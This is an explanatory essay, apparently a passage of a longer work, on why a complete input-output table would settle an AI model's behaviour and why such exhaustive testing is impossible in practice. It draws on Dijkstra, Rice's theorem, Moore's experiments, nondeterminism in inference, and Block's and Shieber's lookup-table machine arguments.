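# Why testing a model on every possible input would tell us everything it does, and why we cannot do it

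## Models, functions and lookup tables

A trained AI model turns inputs into outputs. A chatbot turns a message into a reply, and an image classifier turns a photograph into a label. Suppose someone ran a model on every possible input and recorded each output next to its input. The list would contain the answer to every question about the model's outputs. We could search it to find out whether the model ever gives instructions for making a nerve agent. We could also compare the lists for an old and a new version row by row to find out whether they differ anywhere. Nobody can make such a list for a system that matters, because there are far too many inputs, so people who test AI models run them on a selection of inputs and infer the rest.

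### The basic terms

*Model* here means a trained neural network, or any other program, whose adjustable numbers no longer change. A neural network is a long calculation, largely multiplications and additions. Training sets its adjustable numbers, most of which are *weights* that determine how strongly each intermediate result counts in the next step. The largest LLMs (large language models) have hundreds of billions of these numbers. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that they stay the same while a model is in use, so the model does not keep learning from the people who talk to it. If the weights changed, a recorded result could become false.

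The *input space* of a model is the set of all inputs it can receive, and the *output* is what it returns for a given input. For a lamp with two switches, the input space has four members, because each switch can be up or down, and the output is on or off.

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. In an example from *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, "picture" is a single token, while "picnic" splits into "pic" and "nic". Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers from other fields.

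The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a language model can take into account at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it as a hard architectural limit on a single run. The company that serves a model can also set a lower limit than the architecture allows, and *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes the two limits in its definitions. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.8 takes up to 500,000 tokens in the chat product and a million in the company's coding tool. So the input space depends on how people deploy a model as well as on its weights.

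Everything relevant to a reply has to fit in the context window. A language model keeps no internal state between interactions, as *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) points out, so the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message must all be included in every input. The model therefore processes what looks to the user like one long conversation as a series of separate inputs, each longer than the last.

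Each run of the model outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, rather than the text a user sees. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with smaller shares for thousands of other tokens. A separate step then picks one token, often partly at random, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, so a whole reply takes many runs. It is simplest to treat the list of probabilities as the output and the random pick as a later step outside the model.

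### Two ways to describe a function

In mathematics, a *function* assigns exactly one output to each input. An *extensional* description of a function lists every input with its output. An *intensional* description gives a rule or procedure for getting from input to output. A *lookup table* is the full list of input-output pairs, without a rule for computing the outputs. *Exhaustive enumeration* means making such a table by running a model on every possible input.

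For Leonhard Euler in 1748, and for most mathematicians until the end of the nineteenth century, a function was a formula built from arithmetic and operations such as the logarithm. Twentieth-century students learned that a function is a set of input-output pairs, a definition that *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* credits to Peter Lejeune Dirichlet.

Whether two functions count as the same depends on how we define a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares the rule "add one" with the rule "add two, then subtract one". Both give the same result for every number, so they are the same function if a function is a set of input-output pairs, but they look different as rules because the second has an extra step.

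We use "intensional" (with an s, and unrelated to intentions) as logicians do, to mean a description by rule. The word means something else in the philosophy of language, where two functions are intensionally the same if they agree in every possible world, not only in ours. Arithmetic presumably holds in every possible world, so by that standard "add one" and "add two, take one away" are intensionally the same, and philosophers call the difference between them "hyperintensional".

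Exclusive-or (XOR) makes a good test case because its table is short. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end works like this.

| Left input | Right input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These four rows are the whole function, so anyone who has them knows which output goes with each input. But there is more than one way to produce them.

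One can go *by cases*: check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right input is 1, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. Or one can go *by elimination*: check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and answer 1 only if both checks succeed. Here are the intermediate results, with 1 for a check that succeeds:

| Inputs | By cases: only left | By cases: only right | By cases: output | By elimination: at least one | By elimination: not both | By elimination: output |
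| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns agree in every row, but the intermediate columns differ. Someone who had only the four-row table could not tell which procedure had produced it, and many other procedures would produce the same table. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and negation, with the operations nested at most three deep.

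We can produce the table from a rule by applying the rule to each row's input, which is tedious but takes no insight. We can also always find some rule that fits a given table, but the table doesn't show which rule produced it. A model's *mechanism* is the steps it carries out internally to get from input to output. Even the weights may not be enough to identify a single mechanism. *Paper Spotlight*, a blog post on the work of Méloux and colleagues, sets up a small network for XOR and shows by algebra that the same weights fit both the by-cases and the by-elimination account.

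The weights of a trained network, together with the program that runs them, are an intensional description, a rule that anyone with the necessary computer can apply, even though nobody wrote it and perhaps nobody understands it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah emphasized that the space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, whereas the parameters, even hundreds of billions of them, are a finite description that does not grow that way. He hoped to understand networks as a programmer works out an unfamiliar program from its code, without going through the inputs. Some researchers would reject a complete lookup table even if they could have one. The goal in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation* (2017), which concerns circuits of neurons, is a compact account of how inputs relate to outputs,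 and a footnote rules out a table of all the pairs "even theoretically".

### Three senses of "can be done"

The claim that someone *could* run a model on every input is ambiguous. A task is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. It is *physically possible* if the laws of nature and the matter, energy and time in the universe allow it. It is *feasible* if people can do it with the machines, money and time they have.

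Filling in the table for XOR is possible in every one of these senses, and researchers routinely enumerate somewhat larger input spaces. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports experiments on tiny networks that take three or four bits (zeros or ones) as input, which makes 8 or 16 possible inputs. The researchers wanted to know whether each network could express a given function at all, so they trained it on the function's full table and held nothing back for a separate test. They credited a network with a function only if it got every row right in at least one trial. Because the table covered every possible input, they did not have to infer how the network would behave on untried ones.

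Lookup tables become impractical even for fairly small inputs, because each additional input bit doubles the number of rows. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) describes software that converts single neurons of a trained network into tables. A neuron with 6 input bits needs 64 rows, and one with 20 needs 1,048,576.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example of a table that logic and physics allow but that would take too long to fill in. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he considered how to check a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. He imagined the naive proposal "let us try them all". There are 2⁵⁴ different multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

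What is feasible changes as computers get faster, though. At a billion multiplications a second, 2⁵⁴ of them take about seven months, and a thousand machines sharing the work would finish in about five hours. An enumeration that was hopeless in 1970 is now a modest computing job. But faster computers will not let us enumerate the inputs of a language model with a window of a million tokens. The number of possible inputs itself takes millions of digits to write out, so the obstacle is physical and no amount of money would remove it. Some people still expect faster computers to bring every finite table within reach. Dijkstra thought that people make this sort of mistake because they treat differences of scale as inessential. They can do a thing once, so they assume they can do it twice, and then as many times as they like.

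### The argument in steps

With these distinctions, the argument looks like this:

1. The model's input space is finite.
2. For any single input, running the model yields the output.
3. So a complete table exists, at least as a mathematical object, and it settles every question about which output goes with which input.
4. For models that matter, the table is too large to build.
5. So actual tests cover a part of the input space, and people infer what the model does on the rest.

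For a language model, premise 1 follows from the fixed vocabulary and the limited window. A toy model with three tokens and a window of two has 12 possible inputs, 3 of one token and 9 of two. The count for a real model works the same way, with larger numbers. Premise 2 is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it assumes that the same input always gives the same output, with no hidden memory or randomness. The next section, "What must hold for the table to be complete", examines both premises.

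Step 3 uses "exists" in the logical sense. That is enough for philosophers, who have argued for decades about a machine that only looks up its replies. "The lookup-table machine in philosophy" covers the best-known version, Ned Block's. Step 3 also applies only to questions about outputs. The 56 formulas for XOR show that a complete table leaves other questions unanswered, and "What a complete table leaves unexplained" discusses them. Premise 4 depends on arithmetic and physics, and "How large the table is" gives the calculations.

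The inference in step 5 depends on the assumption that the tested inputs represent the untested ones. Writers on software testing call this a *selection hypothesis*. The section "Testing everything and testing what seemed important" discusses when such an assumption holds, and "How language models are tested" covers what testers of current systems rely on in practice.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from 4 to 5, because the fact that nobody can build the table does not by itself mean that nobody can know what is in it. For example, we can tell from the rule "give 1 when exactly one input is 1" that swapping the inputs of XOR changes nothing, without checking a single row. Premise 4 does defeat *black-box testing*, in which a tester learns about a model only by giving it inputs and observing outputs. Dijkstra concluded that as long as his multiplier stays a black box,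 anyone testing it can only sample, and so "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box". That hope is reasonable for a multiplier, whose designers know what each part is for. A neural network has no designer in that sense, and "Covering every input without listing it" examines how far the same approach gets with one.

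## What must hold for the table to be complete

The argument needs a finite input space and a system that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Either can fail, even for a tester with unlimited time and computing power. A finite table describes a system completely only under four conditions:

1. Inputs come in distinct values and have a maximum length.
2. Everything that affects the output counts as part of the input.
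3. The system has no unknown internal state.
4. The table records any randomness.

### Distinct inputs of limited length

An old-fashioned thermostat with a metal strip responds to any temperature, and between any two temperatures there is a third, so no finite list contains them all. Digital computers avoid this problem by rounding every measurement to one of finitely many values. A pixel in an ordinary digital photograph has 256 possible levels for each of red, green and blue, so there are only finitely many photographs of a given size.

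Inputs also need a maximum length. A program that squares whole numbers of any size has infinitely many inputs, and testing can't even establish that it is a squaring program. Suppose a tester tries every number from 0 to a million and gets the right square each time. A stored table with those answers, which returns 0 for every other number, would pass the same test. However many numbers the tester tries, a large enough table would also pass, so finitely many tests can't distinguish the general program from a table. This problem disappears when the input space is finite and the tester has tried every input, because a table that agrees on all of them computes the same function.

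No general method can determine what a program does by reading its code, as Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The usual modern form of *Rice's theorem* is that, for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever prints the word "bomb". The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program prints "bomb". Given any program and an input for it, we could write a wrapper that runs the program on that input with its printing switched off, and then prints "bomb". The wrapper prints the word if and only if the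 program stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions, so the theorem does not rule out proving things about a given program. He also showed that the general problem remains even for programs that return an answer for every input.

Rice's theorem is not an obstacle for a single run of a language model. There are finitely many possible inputs and each run takes a limited amount of arithmetic, so an algorithm could go through all the inputs and then stop with the right answer. This would take impractically long for a real model, but Rice's theorem is about what algorithms can do however long they take.

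Researchers have built a complete lookup table for a very small language model. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. The model had a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, so it had 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs. The researchers ran it on all 14 and recorded its predictions for the next token.

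A complete table must include nonsensical inputs, because users can type them and the model returns an output for them too. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates how many contexts a model needs to handle by counting only those that grammar and meaning allow, which are far fewer than all possible token sequences. That is reasonable for its purpose of teaching models new words efficiently, but the count is too small for a complete table.

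The limit on length can also disappear when other software runs the model in a loop. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) describes such a loop, using a model from Meta's Llama 4 family and a working text that could grow without limit. At each step, the software gave the model a fixed set of instructions and the two symbols at the current reading position. It then added the one or two symbols the model produced to the end of the text and moved the reading position forward by one symbol. The paper describes a set of instructions with which the model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had earlier reported the same result for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

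A table with 1,857 rows, one for each rule, would cover every input the model receives in this loop. Yet Turing's result implies that no algorithm can determine, for every starting text, whether the loop ever stops. So a complete table of single steps does not answer every question about what happens when the steps repeat without limit. A real computer has finite memory, so the loop can reach only finitely many states, and the obstacle is again their number.

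Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that inherent limits on what language models can compute do not explain their failures at reasoning tasks. This seems to credit the model with universality that the loop provides. A plain lookup table with 1,857 rows would be just as universal in the same loop, and nobody would expect it to reason well. They also got the result with untrained networks, after training separate networks to translate the symbols. This suggests that universality has little to do with what a model has learned.

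### Everything that affects the output counts as input

Suppose a user asks a chatbot "Is the museum open today?" on a Monday and again on a Tuesday, and gets different answers. A table that listed only the user's words would need two outputs in one row. The model also receives the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions, which users usually can't see, and the software may add the date and web search results. If the table lists all the text the model receives, the two questions belong in different rows.

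This is easy to see in the system Schuurmans (2023) describes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, which connects Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory outside the model. In each cycle, the software fetches an instruction from the memory, replaces any references to stored values with the values themselves, and sends the resulting text to the model. It then uses the model's reply to update the memory, including which instruction comes next.

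One of the stored instructions, called A, has a gap for a symbol that is either 0 or 1. The next instruction should be B if the symbol is 0 and A again if it is 1. Someone who logged only the instruction's name would see A lead sometimes to B and sometimes to A, and might conclude that the model was unreliable. Logging the text after the software had filled the gap would show two different inputs, each with a consistent output.

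People who run a model on their own computers can log the whole text. A customer who tests a commercial chatbot usually can't see the hidden instructions, so they don't know which row of the table each test fills in.

The situation is more complicated for an *agent*, a model that software runs repeatedly and whose outputs can be actions, such as running a command or sending an email. The results of each action become part of the next input, so a task can branch at each step depending on which action the agent takes and what happens as a result. If an agent can choose among three actions at each step, and each action can have four results, there are 12 possible courses after one step and 248,832 after five.

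As long as the record of the task fits in the context window, the complete table has a row for every point in this tree. But we can't predict from the table alone which branch the agent will follow, because that depends partly on the world. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. For every list of files the model might see, the table gives the probability that it deletes a folder of photographs. To predict the damage, we would also need to know whether the user's computer has such a folder and whether the photographs exist anywhere else.

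Testers can get around this by putting an agent in a simulated environment with few possible responses. They can then follow every branch, but the results hold only for environments that respond in the same ways.

### No unknown internal state

A vending machine delivers coffee when someone presses the button, but only if money has already been inserted. Its output depends on both the button press and what the machine has stored from earlier inputs, which is called its *internal state*. Testers who know about this state can treat it as another part of the input and add a column for it, but they can't do this for a state they don't know exists.

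The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) for machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from its present state to a next one, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can choose inputs and observe outputs but can't open the machine. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some other experiment. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine and chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

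For example, a box might have one button and one lamp, with each press switching the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. Getting the expected result 100 times would not show that the box always works this way, because a box containing a counter could behave identically for 100 presses and then leave the lamp off forever. Pressing 1,000 times would rule out that box, but not one that changes its behavior after 1,000 presses.

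Moore's theorem applies even when the input space is tiny. The table for XOR has four rows, and a tester can fill it in within seconds. If the device has a hidden counter that reverses its answers after the thousandth use, the tester has tried every input and the table is still wrong. Trying every input is enough only if the device has no memory, and black-box testing alone can't establish that. The tester has to assume it or find it out in another way, for example from the design. (A known upper limit on the number of states would also help, because then a long enough finite test can suffice, as "Testing everything and testing what seemed important" explains.)

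Anyone with a language model's program and weights can often check from the design that only the input text affects the output. Schuurmans notes that a deterministic language model with a limited input length is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states and no other memory. The model's only memory is the text in its window, which the table lists as input.

Someone who can use a model only through a company's website is in the same position as Moore's experimenter. The company may replace the model with a newer one under the same name, or its software may store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. The table can still be complete if the tester sees these notes as part of the input, but otherwise they are a hidden state.

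### Randomness in the table

If a chatbot picks its words partly at random, it can reply differently to the same input, so one recorded reply isn't enough to describe what it does. But if the table records the model's next-token probabilities for each input, we can calculate the probability of any longer reply from its rows.

Suppose that the input is "This mushroom is" and the reply will have two tokens. These three rows of the table are the only ones we need, if all other tokens have probability zero:

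| Input | Next token and its probability |
| --- | --- |
| This mushroom is | "probably" 0.7, "not" 0.3 |
| This mushroom is probably | "edible" 0.9, "poisonous" 0.1 |
| This mushroom is not | "edible" 0.8, "poisonous" 0.2 |

The model begins with "probably" 70% of the time, and in 90% of those cases it continues with "edible", so the probability of "probably edible" is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. In the same way, "probably poisonous" has probability 0.07, "not edible" has 0.24 and "not poisonous" has 0.06. The four add up to 1. The two replies that would encourage someone to eat the mushroom, "probably edible" and "not poisonous", have a total probability of 0.69. A tester who ran the model once would most likely see "probably edible" and learn nothing about the other possible replies.

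The same calculation works for a reply of any length. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(y₁…yₖ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁).

Each factor on the right comes from one row of the table. That row's input is the original input followed by the part of the reply the model has already written.

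Once the text fills the window, the oldest token must be removed before the model can continue. Zekri and colleagues include this step when they describe a language model as a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Each state is a text that fits in the window, and the model moves to the next state by adding a token. Their toy model has 14 states, so a grid giving the probability of every move between states has 14 × 14 = 196 entries. Only 28 of these can be above zero, because each text has two possible continuations.

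The researchers could use this grid to answer questions about texts of unlimited length. They multiplied it by itself many times to find how often the model would produce each three-digit sequence in the long run. This was possible because the model loses access to text that leaves its window, so the number of states is finite. But in the loop that Lewandowski and colleagues used, the software keeps all the text that the model has yet to read, so the number of possible situations is unlimited.

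Most systems also have a *temperature* setting, which controls how random the choice of token is. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. We need only one table for all temperatures, because we can calculate the adjusted probabilities from the original ones. At temperature 0.5, for example, we square each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.84 and 0.16. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

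Computers usually calculate random picks from a starting number called a *seed*, so another way to deal with randomness is to count the seed as part of the input. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option in SGLang, a program for running language models, that lets users set a seed for each request and get repeatable replies even at temperatures above zero.

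### Why temperature zero does not always give the same reply

At temperature zero the model makes no random picks, so the same input should always give the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

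The difference begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again after rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model performs a huge number of additions, and small differences like this can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. The two replies then continue from different text and can drift further apart.

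Rounding alone would not make results differ between runs if the computer always added in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got the same result every time. It found that the unpredictable finishing times of the chip's parallel calculations do not explain why the order varies, though many people had supposed they did.

The order varies because a server handles requests from several users together, in a *batch*. The software divides the work among the parts of the chip in whichever way is fastest for the number of requests in the batch. That number can therefore affect the rounding, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes from one user's request to another's.

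The replies seem random here because the table leaves out an input, which is the set of other requests the server is handling at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server as a whole is deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests always produces the same replies. A table with a row for every possible set of simultaneous requests would need no randomness, but it would be vastly larger, and no single user could look anything up in it, because users don't know what other people are sending.

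A server can also have a hidden state in Moore's sense. To save time, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed. With some software, this changes how the additions are grouped. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the software works in blocks of 32 tokens. If it already has results for 80 tokens and processes 48 new ones separately, it uses five blocks, three for the 80 and two for the 48. Processing all 128 tokens together takes four. So the reply may depend on what the server has processed before.

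*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that replies can also differ significantly with the batch size, the number of chips and the chip version. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference early in the chain can change the reasoning that follows, and sometimes whether the answer is right.

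Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, which is 61.5% longer. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version.

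### The model that fits the table

A language model meets all the conditions if it has fixed weights, a fixed vocabulary and a limited window, and runs on specified hardware and software that always do the arithmetic in the same order. Zekri and colleagues define such a model mathematically as a function that maps each token sequence that fits in the window to a list of next-token probabilities. The rest of the argument, including the calculations in "How large the table is", is about this kind of model.

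A chatbot on a website is this function with other software around it. That software adds hidden instructions, runs searches, picks tokens and may block some replies before the user sees them. To predict what a user sees from the table, we would also need to know what this software does. Much of it is ordinary code that its programmers can read, so in principle they can work out what that code does without testing every case.

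The surrounding software also keeps users from reaching most of the table. If a company puts the same hidden instructions at the start of every conversation, only the rows that begin with those instructions are used. Testing the chatbot gives us no direct evidence about the other rows. Those rows matter if another company uses the same model with different instructions, or if someone obtains the weights and can enter any text.

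## The lookup-table machine in philosophy

Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Most wanted to know whether a machine that talks like a person must be able to think. The example also matters for testing because a table of whole conversations, like the table for XOR, doesn't show which rule produced it.

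The debate began with the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if judges do no better than guessing. Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether they can pass the test.

In 1956, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out a problem with the Turing test. Someone could in principle build a machine with a stored response to every possible input. With the right responses the machine would pass, but they wrote that it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking" (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). They thought a definition of thinking had to include something about how the machine arrives at its responses, according to McDermott (2013)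 in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine for an hour-long test.

He starts with *typable strings*, which are sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many of them in an hour.

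Block then keeps only the *sensible strings*, those that read as a conversation in which at least one speaker makes sense. If the speakers take turns and the judge goes first, every even-numbered sentence has to be a reasonable reply. What is reasonable depends on the conversation, so a nonsensical reply qualifies if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense". Block imagines a large team of programmers, with a very large grant and a lot of time, listing all these strings. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

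The machine stores the finished list on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

Block also describes a version in which the conversations form a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge could make next, and so on. If the judge could make only ten remarks at each turn, a three-turn tree would contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies.

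McDermott shows that both versions amount to a table that pairs the conversation so far with the next reply. In the tree version, the record of the conversation can leave out the machine's own replies, because the judge's remarks determine them. McDermott adds that the table must store a time for every character. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice a machine that did both at the same speed. The contents of the output column therefore depend on what the judge can observe.

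### What Block concluded from it

Block's target was the *behaviourist* view that intelligence is nothing more than a way of behaving. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else. A simple behaviourist definition says that intelligent beings are disposed to reply sensibly. But a paralysed person may be unable to reply, and a clever person may pretend to be stupid. Block therefore gave the behaviourists a better definition, based on the capacity to reply sensibly rather than the tendency to do so. His argument against it has this structure:

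1. If the behaviourist view is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a judge says is intelligent.
2. The machine has this capacity, because it stores a sensible reply to everything the judge could type.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because it only searches for matching text.
4. So the behaviourist view is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

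Premise 2 holds only up to a time limit. Block replied that people can't keep talking forever either, and that the programmers could make a longer table for any longer test.

Premise 3 relies mainly on intuition. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence we see in it belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. We can't judge Jones's own ability from his play. But Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent even without programmers. If the same tape came into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine's information processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

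Block called his conclusion *psychologism*. He claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list, are too simple to count as intelligent. He didn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do, and he counted Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms.

Complete knowledge of behaviour does not settle what produces it, and this narrower point is the one that matters for testing. Suppose the programmers had a perfect theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology and used it to write her replies. She and the machine would then give the same reply in every possible conversation of up to an hour, but she would think about what to say and the machine would search a tape. Block also imagines a third way to produce the same table, a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in their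 body. The three work differently whether or not we call the lookup machine intelligent, so objections to premise 3 do not affect the narrower point.

### Is the machine too big to matter?

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many strings. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. By his calculation, the machine would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

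The tree version needs far less tape, since it stores only one reply to each of the judge's remarks. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, Block's figures give about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so the machine would still be far too large to build.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist view is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single counterexample refutes it. This reply seems right against a definition of intelligence. But according to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot argued in 2009 that Turing never offered a definition. He needed to claim only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the test think, and a physically impossible machine does not refute that claim.

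Size also matters for the narrower point. Someone testing a real system wants to know which mechanisms could be inside it, and can rule out any that would not fit in the universe.

Block suggested that his machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere could be divided without limit, he wrote, there might be no limit to how much information would fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replied that physics limits the information a region can hold, whether or not its matter is infinitely divisible.

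### How long a test the machine could pass

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the length of the longest conversation that the largest possible table could cover. The calculation depends on estimates of how quickly the number of possible conversations grows with length and how much a physical object can store.

For the first, Shieber assumes that English text carries about one bit of information per character. This is much less than the number of letters would suggest, because English is predictable and most letter sequences are not English. With five characters per word and 200 words per minute, a conversation carries 1,000 bits per minute, or 16.7 per second. Every extra bit doubles the number of conversations the machine must be ready for, so after t seconds there are about 2^(16.7t) of them. If the machine needs at least one bit of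 storage for each, a machine with S bits can last no longer than

t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

For the second estimate, Shieber generously allows one bit in every *Planck volume*, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. He first lets the machine fill the whole universe, with a radius of about 6.9 billion light years, which gives around 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, so the machine lasts 610 / 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

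A machine of that size would be useless in a conversation, because signals from most of its storage would take billions of years to arrive. In a 37-second test, only storage within 37 light-seconds of the judge can make a difference. A sphere of that radius holds enough for only 27.2 seconds of conversation. In a test that short, even less storage is within reach, and repeating the calculation soon gives a stable limit of 27.1 seconds. The limit falls to about 18 seconds if Shieber uses the quantum gravity result that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume.

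These machines still store information far more densely than any real device. At one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius could sustain 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about 19 words. Shieber's blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits this machine better than the ones at the limits of physics.

We can question some of Shieber's assumptions. The tree version has to branch only on what the judge says, so the machine could last longer if it talked a lot or if the judge typed slowly. But the machine is limited by the number of words it must be ready for, and 27 seconds at Shieber's rate is only about 90 words. Even large errors about storage would not change the conclusion. In the 2007 paper, Shieber calculated that a universe with room for 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would still be too small for a conversation of about 800 words.

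A machine could pass a longer test if it had stored the particular conversations that came up. Shieber's 2007 paper deals with this by comparing a test to throwing darts at random at a board with a red area. If three quarters of the darts land on red, the red area is probably large, and more darts make this more certain. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations, and even half the table is far too big to store.

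Shieber accepts that the lookup machine is logically possible but concludes that it is no objection to the Turing Test. He shows that if a machine's storage is limited, good performance on enough random conversations rules out a pure lookup table. The conversations must be random because a small table is enough if the judge asks only questions that the machine's builders could predict.

A physical limit doesn't rule out mixtures of memory and other methods. Block suggested a hybrid with a small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot from 1966. If a user mentioned their father, for example, ELIZA could ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. McDermott insists that the philosophical argument must be about an exhaustive table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. But testers have to take hybrids seriously, because people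 can build them.

### Adding numbers with and without a table

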